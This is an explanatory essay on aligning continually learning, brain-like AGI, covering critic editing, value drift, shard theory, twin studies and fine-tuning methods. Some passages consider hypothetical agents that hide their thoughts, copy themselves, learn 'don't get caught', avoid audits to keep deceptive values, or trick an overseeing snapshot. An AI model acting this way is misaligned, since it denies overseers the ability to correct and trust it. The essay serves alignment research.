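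Some concepts may also require an agent that acts. A model could learn from films what it looks like when one person is honest with another, but "I am being honest" is a different concept. *Plan for mediocre alignment* points out that, without much better tools for reading networks, developers could identify such a concept only by observing the AGI while it is being sincere. They could not do this with a model that has only watched and never acted. Byrnes adds that an AGI might need a robot body for part of its training to learn that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not, which would make the method slower and more expensive than its competitors.

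### Curiosity is already a reward

An agent that has to explore needs a reason to go to one place rather than another. Even learning from a single event can depend on what an animal does next. Tolman's student Hudson gave rats an electric shock as they ate from a cup in front of a striped pattern. One shock usually made them avoid the pattern for weeks. Hudson noticed that the rats seemed to look around afterwards for what had hit them. When Hudson made the pattern and the cup vanish at the instant of the shock, many of the rats never learned to avoid them.

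Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar, Oleh Rybkin and colleagues presented in 2020, shows how an artificial agent can explore before it has a task. It trains several small networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for reaching situations where they disagree:

r = (1/K) Σ ‖p_k − p̄‖²

K is the number of networks, p_k is the prediction of network k, and p̄ is their average. In familiar situations the networks have learned to make the same predictions, so the reward is close to zero. In new ones their predictions differ, so the agent is rewarded for exploring them. After this exploration, the researchers supplied a reward function for a task, and the agent learned the task inside its world model. On a set of simulated control problems, it performed nearly as well as an earlier Dreamer agent that had the task's reward from the start.

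So exploring first and adding the task later can work, at least in small simulations. But the agent already had the goal of seeking disagreement while it explored, so developers who inspected it at that point would not be looking at a system without a goal.

Plan2Explore avoids this problem by using one actor to explore and training another for the task. Developers can discard the explorer and keep only what it learned about the world. Discarding the explorer would be harder with a brain-like AGI, which would have to keep choosing what to read and think about, as well as where to go, even after it had its final goals. Curiosity would then be a permanent part of its reward. An explorer capable of investigating people thoroughly enough to learn what honesty is might also learn that its developers planned to replace it. Plan2Explore was tested on simulated robots, so its results provide no evidence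 about that risk.

### Imitation comes back in

Dreamer 4 starts its practice from behaviour copied from people, so it reintroduces imitation, which Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would not use. This is mostly good for alignment, because the KL penalty now helps preserve competent, human-like play. If practice needs to change that play only slightly, the agent may keep some of the human players' habits that nobody thought to reward.

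The evidence that such a design needs imitation is mixed. Dreamer 4 relied on imitation for the long search for a diamond. V-JEPA 2 learned what movements do from the operators' failures as well as their successes, then chose its own movements by planning, without imitating the operators. It did better than the model trained by imitation, but its tasks took only a few short steps, and people supplied pictures of the steps in between.

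Developers might therefore keep the imitation for long tasks simply because it works. An agent that practised far beyond human ability would gradually lose this advantage, because a penalty strong enough to preserve human habits would also hinder superhuman ones.

### When the features move

If the world model keeps learning, the patterns that the reward function refers to may change. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, with weights w, of the numbers c in the agent's picture of the world:

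r = w·c

and suppose honesty corresponds to one direction in this space of numbers, which w matches exactly. If further learning turns that direction by an angle φ while w stays the same, the reward for an honest act is multiplied by cos φ. At 60 degrees it falls by half, and at 90 degrees it disappears. The agent has not forgotten what honesty is, but its reward function now refers to something else.

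Neither system tests this, because both freeze the part that the goals depend on. V-JEPA 2's encoder stays fixed after training on internet video, and Dreamer 4's world model stays fixed while the agent practises. Hafner and colleagues report that letting the whole network learn during practice brings small further gains, but that developers must then also keep training it on predictions, copied behaviour and rewards to preserve what those parts do. This suggests that the problem arises even over a single phase of training in a single game.

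Their remedy is to keep practising the old labelled examples, much as replay preserves refusals in language models. This should work if the concept stays the same and only its place in the network changes. *Plan for mediocre alignment* describes a worse case, in which the concept splits as the agent learns more. An agent might start with one idea of honesty and later distinguish between never saying anything false and never leaving anyone with a false belief. If the old examples fit both, they can't determine which one the reward should follow. People would have to label new cases whenever this happened, and by then they would be correcting an agent that already had goals.

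## Changing what a half-trained agent values

To correct an agent that already has goals, developers could try to write a new goal into it by editing its critic, as Byrnes suggests in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). This would be something like an alignment pass, but it would happen in the middle of the agent's learning instead of at the end.

Byrnes had no strong reason to expect the plan to succeed or to fail. He would have suggested it if somebody had published a working brain-like AGI the next day, because he knew of no better plan. He was hoping for a future much better than the present, though not the best possible one.

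### Making someone love the moon

Byrnes first imagines this kind of edit in a person. Suppose a teenager hears the person she most admires say that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is, and she is won over. Her critic now values one concept, the moon, more than it did before. Because of that one change, she will probably spend more evenings looking at the moon, might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and would try to stop a supervillain from blowing it up.

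In Byrnes's simple model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average over the concepts in it:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the valence of a concept, and each w is the share of attention that concept gets. Suppose the teenager considers a night at an observatory, and her attention is split equally between the moon and standing in the cold. If the moon has a valence of 0 and the cold has a valence of −4, the thought has a valence of −2, and she stays at home. If the moon's valence rises to 10, the thought's valence rises to 3, and she goes.

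The average alone would give the wrong valence to the thought of a supervillain blowing up the moon, because that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that people imagine such an event in two steps, first with the moon there and then with it gone, and that the brain responds to the change, much as temporal-difference learning does. The valence drops from 10 to 0, and this change of −10 makes the thought very unpleasant. He is unsure of the details, but the plan depends on something like this being true, because an agent that loves human flourishing must also hate the idea of losing it.

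Byrnes believes that the brain's learning algorithm can attach valence to any concept, such as the moon, and that an AGI's plausibly could too. Strictly speaking, it makes no sense to call the moon good, because it is neither a plan that people can carry out nor a state of the world they can bring about. A clever person may notice this and love the moon anyway, because any chain of reasons for wanting something has to end in a thought that simply appeals to her.

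### From the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as his example of a concept to make an AGI value. An AGI that has seen a lot of human language will have this concept, because it needs the concept to understand what people mean by the words.

Once developers had found and checked the matching pattern of activity and given it a very high valence, they would have to decide what to do about the agent's other values. If they set all other valences to zero, an agent that could foresee everything would still recharge its battery, because it would see that this eventually helps people flourish. A real agent can't work out every small action this way, so it needs some habits that appeal to it directly. Brains seem to acquire these by passing value back from outcomes to the actions that lead to them. If keeping a to-do list helps someone get what she wants, the list itself gains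 some valence after a few repetitions. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while the agent builds new ones that serve the planted goal.

The source code would not distinguish ends from means, however, so an agent reflecting on what mattered to it might choose a means over the end it serves. Byrnes hopes the agent would choose the planted goal, because a means gets its valence from the goal and has less of it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step that always leads to something worth 10 is worth 9, and the step before that is worth 8.1, so the goal would rank only slightly above the nearest steps.

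The choice of concept also matters. Byrnes considered coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought for longer. He decided against it because he had no idea what it would look like in practice, and in his mind it most resembled philosophical blog posts. A commenter had proposed the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are, but Byrnes thought this was a chain of several thoughts, and the edit needs a single concept.

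Byrnes argues that an agent that values human flourishing wouldn't cheat by persuading itself that "human flourishing" means hydrogen, because it would first have to think of that plan and would judge it by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon doesn't try to convince herself that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon.

A commenter replied that people do this sort of thing all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject their arms with oil to look muscular. Someone who knows the moon only as a white circle in the sky might be satisfied with protecting a white circle. Byrnes's argument therefore gives some reason to expect the agent to protect the concept it has, but doesn't guarantee that this is the concept its developers meant.

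### When to make the edit

Developers have to make the edit after the agent understands human flourishing but before it is both willing and able to stop them, for instance by hiding its thoughts or making backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes the understanding will come long before the ability to resist. Language models learn a good deal about such concepts from text alone, which provides some indirect support for this hope.

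An early edit within this period would attach the value to a crude concept. A later edit could use a better concept, but the agent would be more capable by then. Developers could pause training and save copies, so the period wouldn't have to last long. But they would have to recognise the period, and an agent hiding its abilities would look much like one that didn't have them yet.

This is why Byrnes suggests starting with passive learning, when the agent has no goals to protect from the edit and no practice in acting on the world. He also suggests keeping the agent in an isolated computing environment.

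### Retargeting a search

Wentworth proposed something similar in "Just Retarget the Search" (2022). He assumes that a trained AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it, and that some of the AI's internal concepts will match human ones. Developers with good enough tools for reading networks could then find where the AI represents its goal and replace it with the concept they want.

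According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main difference between Wentworth's and Byrnes's views is which parts of the AI are learned and which parts programmers write. Wentworth expects a single learned structure to contain both beliefs and desires implicitly, so developers would have to find the search process before they could redirect it. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate, though connected, from the start, so developers would know where the critic was and would only have to find the concept. If Byrnes is right about the design, the edit would be easier in a brain-like AGI than in a network where planning emerged on its own.

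Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, was more favourable in 2023 and considered Byrnes's plan one of the two most promising available. He thought it would work for any reinforcement learner with a critic, add little to the cost of training, and use the agent's own knowledge to define its goal. He also thought developers could pause training at around human level, because deep networks learn fairly predictably until they begin to direct their own learning. This is less reassuring for a brain-like AGI, which might begin to direct its own learning quite early. Herd had found no compelling argument that the plan would fail, but he expected it to produce only a loose initial alignment, and it was still unclear whether that would last in an agent that kept learning.

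### How a planted value fades

Byrnes's plan includes almost no correction after the edit. In the comments, he contrasts this with a child who loves sweets, eats too many and feels sick. Innate circuits in her brain send a negative reward, and she comes to like sweets less. A brain-like AGI would have such a process by default, but Byrnes deliberately left it out of the plan.

Suppose developers leave the critic's simple learning rule unchanged and the reward function gives nothing for human flourishing. With a learning rate of 0.1, a planted value of 10 falls to about 3.5 after ten updates and 0.05 after 50.

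The rule that looks ahead can slow this down. If each thought about flourishing leads to another one, the critic's high estimate for the second thought supports its estimate for the first. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the update becomes

V ← V + 0.1(0.99V − V) = 0.999V

so the value loses only 0.1 percent each time.

| Updates | Planted value, simple rule | Planted value, looking ahead |
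|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 500 | practically 0 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.07 |

The second column of values is a best case, since real trains of thought wander. In either case the value fades only when the concept is active. An agent that worked for human flourishing all day would therefore stop caring about it sooner than one that rarely thought about it.

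### Keeping the value in place

Developers could also change the reward function to give the agent a reward of 10 whenever the concept was active. Under the simple rule, the planted value would then stay at 10. But the agent can activate the concept just by thinking about it, so daydreaming about flourishing would produce the same reward as bringing it about. To reward only real improvements, the code would have to detect them, and developers who could write such code would hardly need to edit the critic.

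*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes another option, which is to protect the edited entry. Developers would patch the learning algorithm so that the planted desire could never fade and no other desire could become comparably strong.

The second half of this patch turns out to be essential. Suppose the valence of flourishing is fixed at 10, and the agent works in a hospital without getting any reward for it. Its thoughts there are half about flourishing and half about the hospital. The critic is still trying to predict a reward of 0, and the only valence it can change is the hospital's, so it lowers that until

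0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

The agent would love flourishing as much as before but would have learned to dislike the place where it could help. If the patch kept all other valences between −2 and 2, the thought's valence could not fall below 4. Byrnes thinks weak secondary desires would be enough for a very capable agent. The bigger problem is that the patch would also protect mistakes. If developers had picked the wrong pattern, experience would not correct it.

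Developers could also stop the critic from learning altogether while the agent continued to update its beliefs. The agent could then not form new habits and would have to rely on planning. Byrnes thinks it might lose little ability, depending on how much it already plans.

Byrnes still considers a complete stop too crude. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a network tends to learn the real pattern in its data before the noise. But an agent won't necessarily learn what its programmers intended before it learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Byrnes is fairly sure that an agent punished for misleading people would learn "don't get caught" first, because that is more directly connected to how people react. Stopping early would then preserve that lesson instead of the intended one.

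### When the concept comes apart

Even when a value is protected, the agent keeps revising the concept it is attached to. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described an extreme case, which he called an ontological crisis. An agent's goal may be defined in terms of its model of the world, so when the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

Human concepts can also become ambiguous when things that used to occur together no longer do. A stopped heart once went together with permanent unconsciousness and decay, so it hardly mattered which of them "death" referred to. With heart transplants, a person's heart could stop without the other two following, and people had to decide what they had meant by "death".

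Suppose an agent's concept of flourishing splits into feeling happy and living as one chooses. If both new concepts start at a valence of 0, the agent no longer cares about either. If both inherit the old valence of 10, its decisions depend on how much attention it gives to each. Say one plan drugs everyone into permanent bliss, which fits the happiness concept perfectly and doesn't fit the choice concept at all. Another plan gives people ordinary good lives, which fits each concept to 60 percent. With equal attention, the drug plan scores 5 and the ordinary lives score 6. But if happiness gets 70 percent of the attention, a split no developer would have chosen, the drug plan scores 7 and the agent prefers it.

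Byrnes adds that the agent might form a new preference more or less at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. A person in this position would keep thinking about the new case and notice how she felt about it, but an agent without human social instincts would have no such feelings to guide it.

Byrnes thinks the plan looks safer than it is because people and the agent would understand "flourishing" differently. The word is largely a synonym for "good", so people use their whole moral sense to judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, and the word seems to fit new cases well. The agent would have only a bundle of associations with the word, and Byrnes expects it to make surprisingly blatant mistakes.

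Language models already give sensible answers about strange futures, but Byrnes replies that these futures are not really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that people learn much of their morality from culture and don't base it on instinct alone. For example, hardly anyone before the 18th century had utilitarian intuitions, but some people now feel them strongly. If the commenter is right, an agent could learn much of what it needs to extend the concept, though it would still need a reason to care about the result.

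Choosing a different concept for the agent to value may not help. Many researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and doesn't manipulate its supervisors. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, as if nothing had caused Bob to want what he wanted. An agent that could predict people very well would see causes behind every decision, including the effects of whatever it told them. Its desire not to manipulate anyone might then stop constraining its plans, because it could think of anything it did as helpful advice.

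Humans can be helpful even though they have the same confused concepts. Byrnes points out that the moon seems to follow people as they walk at night, and that this illusion wouldn't stop anyone from working at NASA. But an engineer plans lunar trajectories with equations that leave the illusion out. By analogy, a sophisticated agent would plan with its accurate model of people, which might not contain the concept of manipulation.

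One commenter suspected that a better concept exists. They argued that a mind that solves problems by dividing them into parts has to prevent the process working on one part from taking over the others, so any general intelligence may need some internal version of non-manipulation. Byrnes was not convinced that minds are divided this way, and the commenter admitted that the argument left the concept unspecified.

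Other researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to keep its meaning however the agent's understanding changes. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he knows of no concept that would be precise in every future the agent could create, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world from other AGIs.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his plan and saw it as one end of a spectrum. That end is under-sculpting, which means stopping or limiting the critic's updates, so the agent keeps desires that further experience might have corrected. The main danger is that those desires will have unexpected results as the agent's concepts change. At the other end, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting, the critic keeps learning until the agent's desires match the reward function almost perfectly, including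 the function's mistakes. The main danger there is specification gaming.

People can have under-sculpted reactions too. Someone with a strong fear of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without losing the fear, because just thinking of a spider triggers it, which then seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous. Carefully designed exposure therapy can restart the learning.

Researchers disagree about how bad under-sculpting would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an agent that gradually goes wrong or makes philosophical errors, or even a fairly good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes tends to expect the more drastic outcomes. He suspects that most human ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding would clear up, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

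*My AGI safety research* objects that the plan seems to conflict with continuous learning and would create a kind of motivation unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. It also says that "the whole spectrum stinks", referring to the range between the two sketched solutions, this plan and the reward function based on social instincts.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) restates the problem as a dilemma about whether the agent's desires should ever stop updating. Byrnes had kept switching between the two options because he saw faults in both.

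He now leans towards continued updating, because people already live that way. In 2025 he associated limited updating with human kindness, but he has since withdrawn part of that view. He now thinks that limiting updates by itself produces phobias and caution, and that kindness depends on pointing the reward at the right thing.

If developers follow this advice, a value planted by editing the critic would influence what the agent does and learns for as long as the value lasts. After that, the agent would want whatever its reward function had taught it to want, unless it had acted to protect the planted value while it still held it.

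## Whether early values last

Developers of a brain-like AGI, like parents, try to shape a learner that will keep learning long after they lose control of it, so an obvious suggestion is to bring the AGI up well. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) take up Alan Turing's idea of a "child AI" that starts with little knowledge and learns what its teachers want it to know. They stress that the AI's experience matters as well as its design.

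### Raising an AGI in a family

A loving home doesn't have the same effect on every learner. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, often with terrible injuries as a result. It also quotes a blog post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that children respond to kindness because evolution built that response into them. A loving childhood would not change the goals of an AI that wanted only paperclips.

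Byrnes thinks an AGI would need both suitable innate social drives, which its reward function would supply, and suitable experience. If it had those drives, he thinks raising it in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that this is necessary or practical. An AGI that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. But if its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation with people, the conversation alone would take 30 weeks, and a competitor who skipped it would finish much sooner.

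Several copies could talk to different people at once and then merge what they had learned. Byrnes also suggests letting the AGI watch sped-up videos in which developers have marked who deserves admiration, a kind of control that parents don't have over which classmates their child looks up to.

### Why Byrnes would mostly forget about childhood

Byrnes doubts that any upbringing would matter for long. He argues that developers who want an AGI to stay aligned in the real world should "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because the AGI will settle into whatever its reward function favours in the world it actually lives in, and developers can't design that world.

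*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) argues that children don't simply acquire habits and keep them for life. A child learns what feels rewarding around her parents, later among her friends, and later as an adult at work. Adults change jobs, cities and partners, and along the way they try many ways of behaving and find the ones that suit them. Someone whose innate drives make authoritarian ideas appealing might show no sign of it in a sheltered childhood, but will probably come across those ideas eventually.

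Parents don't control a child's rewards very well even while she lives at home. Byrnes imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts slightly rewarding and has them 3,000 times a day. Her parents praise her a few times a day without knowing what she is thinking, and she may dislike the praise. Developers would have much more control over an AGI's rewards because they write the reward function.

### The evidence from twins and adopted children

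The main evidence for this view comes from behaviour genetics, which Byrnes reviews in *Heritability* (2025). Twin studies compare identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The usual model divides the variation in a trait into three parts. A is the part due to genes whose effects simply add up, C is the part due to the environment that siblings share, and E is everything else, including luck and measurement error. The correlations between twins are then

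r(identical) = A + C
r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

which gives

A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))
C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. This is roughly what studies find for adults in rich countries, though the numbers vary by trait.

Adoption studies mostly find that adopted siblings who grew up together are not much more alike as adults than two strangers, and that biological siblings are about as alike whether they grew up together or apart. If divorce or a parent's bad temper had a large effect on adult personality, growing up in the same home should make people more similar.

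A small C still implies some effect. If the shared environment accounts for 5 percent of the variation, a home one standard deviation above average shifts the trait by √0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

The shared environment strongly affects some outcomes, such as which religion or political party people identify with, though not how liberal or conservative they are overall. It affects whether they go to college about as much as genes do, probably because most people decide this while living with their parents. Regional accents from childhood also last.

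Byrnes explains these exceptions in two ways. Childhood can set a default that people never bother to change, and it can make them aware of an option they would otherwise have missed, such as an obscure hobby. But people don't miss the option of lying. By adulthood, a person has had about 200,000 hours of experience, and she has certainly tried lying and found out whether it appeals to her. By the same reasoning, developers couldn't keep an AGI honest just by never showing it a lie.

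Crime may be another exception, and it is closer than accents to what developers worry about. One commenter cited a study in which the shared environment explained 26 percent of the variation in criminal behaviour, measured up to about age 20, but wasn't sure how representative the study was. Many people have only just left home at that age, so the result may not show whether the effect lasts.

### What critics say about the numbers

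Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist whose work Byrnes draws on, warns against taking the exact percentages seriously. Twin studies assume that parents don't treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical, which is hard to check. Adoption studies are also imperfect, because agencies don't place babies at random. Turkheimer still accepts the general pattern because many kinds of study find it.

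Twin studies can also hide a real effect of the home when genes work in combination. Fraternal twins share half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of those genes. If gene pairs account for 40 percent of the variation in a trait and the shared environment for 10 percent, identical twins will correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.2. The formula then gives a C of −0.1, although the true value is 0.1 and a share of variation can't be negative. Byrnes thinks such combinations matter a great deal for personality, so he relies on adoption studies for the claim about upbringing.

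Gamma makes the more basic criticism that heritability, as behaviour geneticists define it, is of little use overall. An example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks shows part of the problem. If a society starved and bullied red-haired children, genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence, even though other people caused the harm.

Byrnes thinks adult personality is heritable largely because people inherit different innate rewards. But a commenter on his 2023 essay noted that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could become anxious with the same innate rewards as everyone else. This possibility weakens the inference from genes to reward functions. The adoption results support the claim that the home a child grows up in has little lasting effect, but they don't show that differences in personality come from the reward function instead.

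### What human families can't tell us about machines

Heritability describes differences within a population, so it can't measure the effect of anything that everyone shares. Nearly all the people in these studies had human drives and grew up among humans, so the studies can't show what would happen to an agent with different drives, or to one whose early experience consisted of a million hours of video.

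Byrnes accepts that people from very different cultures have lastingly different ideas of a good life, and that children who grew up in the worst Romanian orphanages suffered terrible effects. An AGI's childhood could be further from the ordinary than either. He also concedes that people might need unlimited time to settle into whatever suits them best. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance each year of discovering a way of life that its reward function prefers. The chance that it has found one is 5 percent after one year and 87 percent after 40. An AGI that did something momentous in its first year would therefore probably act on the values of its childhood.

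Grown children also live among people who can punish or avoid them, and this may be partly why they behave well. Byrnes fears that human-like drives depend on such a balance of power, which an AGI could escape.

The large value of E is also a reason for caution. Identical twins from the same home still differ a good deal, and researchers who measured differences in parenting, friends and teachers found that these explained almost none of the variation. Some of E is only measurement error, but two AGIs with the same code and upbringing might also turn out differently for reasons nobody could identify. Developers can at least test this by repeating an upbringing with different random starting weights.

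### Shard theory and values that protect themselves

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope expect early values to have a much more lasting influence. In their shard theory, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it, without itself becoming the goal. A toddler who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for juice the next time she sees it. A shard is a learned influence of this kind that becomes active in particular situations, and Turner and Pope think a person's values consist of many shards.

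A person's shards influence what she does, which affects the rewards she gets and which shards grow. A girl who comes to love music early will practise, make musical friends and get many of her rewards from music. She may never find out that she would have enjoyed football more. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay argued that there are so many possible sources of reward that trying the others could take longer than a lifetime.

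The case that early values last becomes stronger once the learner understands her own learning. Suppose a woman refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to come to want it. Her critic assigns taking the drug a value of −2, but her innate reward for taking it would be 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one dose would raise the value to −0.8 and a second would raise it to 0.28, so she would start to find the idea attractive. If she never takes the drug, she never gets the reward, and her critic can't learn from it. She can know all this and still refuse, because she judges the plan by her current values.

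An AGI would have the same reason to protect its values and better means of doing so. It could lower its own learning rates, or build a tool to review each change to its desires and undo it before it takes effect. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares its motive to that of a man leading a long disarmament project, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Turner's 2022 proposal for an AI that wants to make diamonds relies on the AI protecting its values in this way, because it learns to like diamonds early on and later becomes clever enough to manage its own value drift. If this worked for a better goal, developers would need to get the agent's values right only once, and the agent would then use its intelligence to help keep them right.

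Byrnes agrees that agents with long-term goals will tend to protect their desires, but he doesn't think they always will. People often welcome changes in what they want and think of themselves as older and wiser, although he admits this may be a rationalisation.

The twin and adoption evidence counts against the version of shard theory in which the values parents teach usually resist later change. If that version were right, people who grew up in the same home should be more alike as adults than they are. The evidence doesn't rule out shard theory, because siblings have different friends and chance experiences, and the effects of shards formed from those would be counted in E, the variance attributed to nonshared environment.

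Avoidance only stops the agent from learning from the experiences it avoids, so a value that ordinary life never rewards can still fade, as a planted one would. The musician's love of music lasts because playing keeps rewarding her. Early values should therefore last best when the reward function keeps supporting them and the agent avoids whatever would compete with them.

### Irreversible acts and avoided experiences

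Researchers who work on language models worry a lot about wrong generalisation, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this worry mostly assumes a system that stops learning once people start using it, because an agent that keeps learning can correct its critic by acting.

Byrnes's argument seems right for acts that the agent repeats often, but it is weaker for rare decisions. With a learning rate of 0.1, one experience removes only a tenth of the error, so an agent that valued an act at 10 when its true reward was 0 would still value it at 9 afterwards. The correction also brings the critic closer to the reward function, which may itself be wrong.

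He allows two exceptions. Correction comes too late when an agent does something nobody can undo, such as building a new AGI or copying itself to computers its developers don't control. And an agent that deliberately avoids an experience never gets the correction that experience would have provided.

An agent that foresees how an experience would change its values can deliberately avoid that experience, which can preserve bad values as well as good ones. An honest agent might turn down work that rewards lying because it doesn't want to become a liar. An agent that has come to enjoy deceiving people might avoid audits and training exercises that would make deception unpleasant. Ryan Greenblatt calls something similar "exploration hacking", though Byrnes finds the name misleading because the result can be good.

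Much depends on what the agent values when it first becomes able to protect its values. Those values depend on the order in which it learned things, its training environment and perhaps its random starting weights. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it a fairly minor danger, since people could still make some guesses about the outcome. Path-dependence still makes the agent harder to predict than one that simply pursues its reward, because developers can at least read the reward function. It also makes the agent's childhood matter more than Byrnes's starting point suggests.

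### Letting an earlier version veto changes

Developers could try to protect good early values by saving a snapshot of the AGI while it still seems well-meaning, running the snapshot from time to time, and letting it veto some of the later version's plans. Byrnes considers this a reasonable idea, maybe even a good one, but not a complete solution. The later version might learn to trick the snapshot. It might also have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back, as a person's younger self might.

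The snapshot may also fail to understand what it is judging. Byrnes makes this argument about weaker AIs that supervise stronger ones, and it applies here too. If an AGI has spent six months planning a company, each decision depends on things it learned during those months. Even a supervisor that checks only one decision in a thousand would need almost all of that knowledge. A frozen snapshot won't have it, and a snapshot that studies the later version's ideas will go through some of the same changes and may lose the values that made it trustworthy.

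Developers could replace the snapshot every day so that it never had much to catch up on, but small changes would add up. If each day's snapshot approved a version that kept 99 percent of its predecessor's good values, less than 3 percent of the original values would be left after a year. An older snapshot would notice the total change more easily but understand less of the reasoning behind it.

A veto would be most useful for acts that nobody can undo, because the effects of a mistaken approval could be permanent, and vetoing one by mistake would often only delay it. These acts should be far rarer than ordinary decisions, so the snapshot and the developers could spend more time studying each one. The later version could still deceive the snapshot, and developers would have to make sure that it couldn't act without the snapshot's approval. A veto also wouldn't stop the agent from quietly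 avoiding some experiences, because the agent would have no action to submit for approval.

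## Which fine-tuning methods would still work

Most of today's alignment methods are designed for models that have stopped changing. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment "goes out the window" once models keep learning, because developers apply these methods before release and can't keep repeating them. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

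For a brain-like AGI, the cost of repeating training may be a smaller problem than the lack of human-like behaviour for training to select from. Cursor already repeats reinforcement learning on Composer about every five hours, so developers can repeat at least some training, but repetition can't supply the missing behaviour. Freezing the weights of an agent that had learned everything through reward would solve only the first problem. Its test results would stay valid, but a KL penalty would still have no well-behaved starting model to keep the agent close to.

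The table compares three designs that would all keep learning while in use. A reward-first agent learns from reward from its first step, as DreamerV3 does. A world-model-first agent gets its goals only after it has learned to predict the world, as Dreamer 4 does. A learning language model goes through pretraining and an alignment pass, then keeps changing after release, as Composer does.

A method fails if it doesn't work even right after developers apply it. It weakens if it works only partly or if later learning reduces its effect. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so the verdicts for the other two designs are judgements.

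| Method | Features it depends on | Reward-first agent | World-model-first agent | Learning language model | Would freezing a reward-first agent restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Human-like behaviour, final stage | Fails | Weakens if the agent imitates, otherwise fails | Weakens | No |
| Preference tuning with a KL penalty | Human-like behaviour, final stage | Fails | Weakens if the agent imitates, otherwise fails | Weakens | No |
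| Character training from a constitution | Human-like behaviour, final stage, concepts before goals | Fails | Weakens if the agent imitates, otherwise fails | Weakens | No |
| Training on synthetic documents | Human-like behaviour, concepts before goals | Weakens (teaches facts, not values) | Weakens (teaches facts, but before the agent has goals) | Weakens | No |
| Refusal training | Human-like behaviour, final stage | Fails | Weakens if the agent imitates, otherwise fails | Weakens | No |
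| Filtering training data | Final stage | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Mostly |
| Unlearning | Final stage | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens quickly | Mostly |
| Probes and steering vectors | Final stage | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Yes |
| Evaluation before release | Final stage | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Yes |
| Rollback to a saved version | Final stage, or concepts before goals | Weakens | Survives | Survives | No |

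### Methods that need human-like behaviour

Fine-tuning on demonstrations works for language models because they learn to act by copying text. Developers could train the actor of a reward-first agent to copy people, but its critic would keep rating actions by the rewards they bring, so copied habits that earned nothing would disappear. Freezing the agent right after the copying would preserve those habits, but it would also limit the agent to the abilities that the demonstrations contained.

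The KL penalty in preference tuning needs a starting model worth staying close to. For a language model that keeps learning, that model could be the last version its developers tested. The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests letting the changed model generate text until its total KL divergence from the tested version passes a limit, then switching to the tested version.

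Limiting how far a new version can move from the tested one might not prevent harm, though. If the tested version complies with a harmful request 2 percent of the time, a version that always complies differs from it on that choice by only ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. A version that had learned many harmless new facts could easily be further away. This may partly explain why a KL penalty hardly helped in the experiments by Bach and colleagues.

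Character training also relies heavily on what pretraining provides. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model whose developers published many intermediate versions. They prompted the model to show a trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations:

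v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Adding a multiple of a trait's steering vector to the model's activations makes the model show more of that trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and the traits may have formed even earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherent text. Vectors from early versions of the model still steered the finished chatbot. Alignment training weakened the evil and sycophantic traits, mainly during preference tuning, but it selected among characters that had already formed in pretraining.

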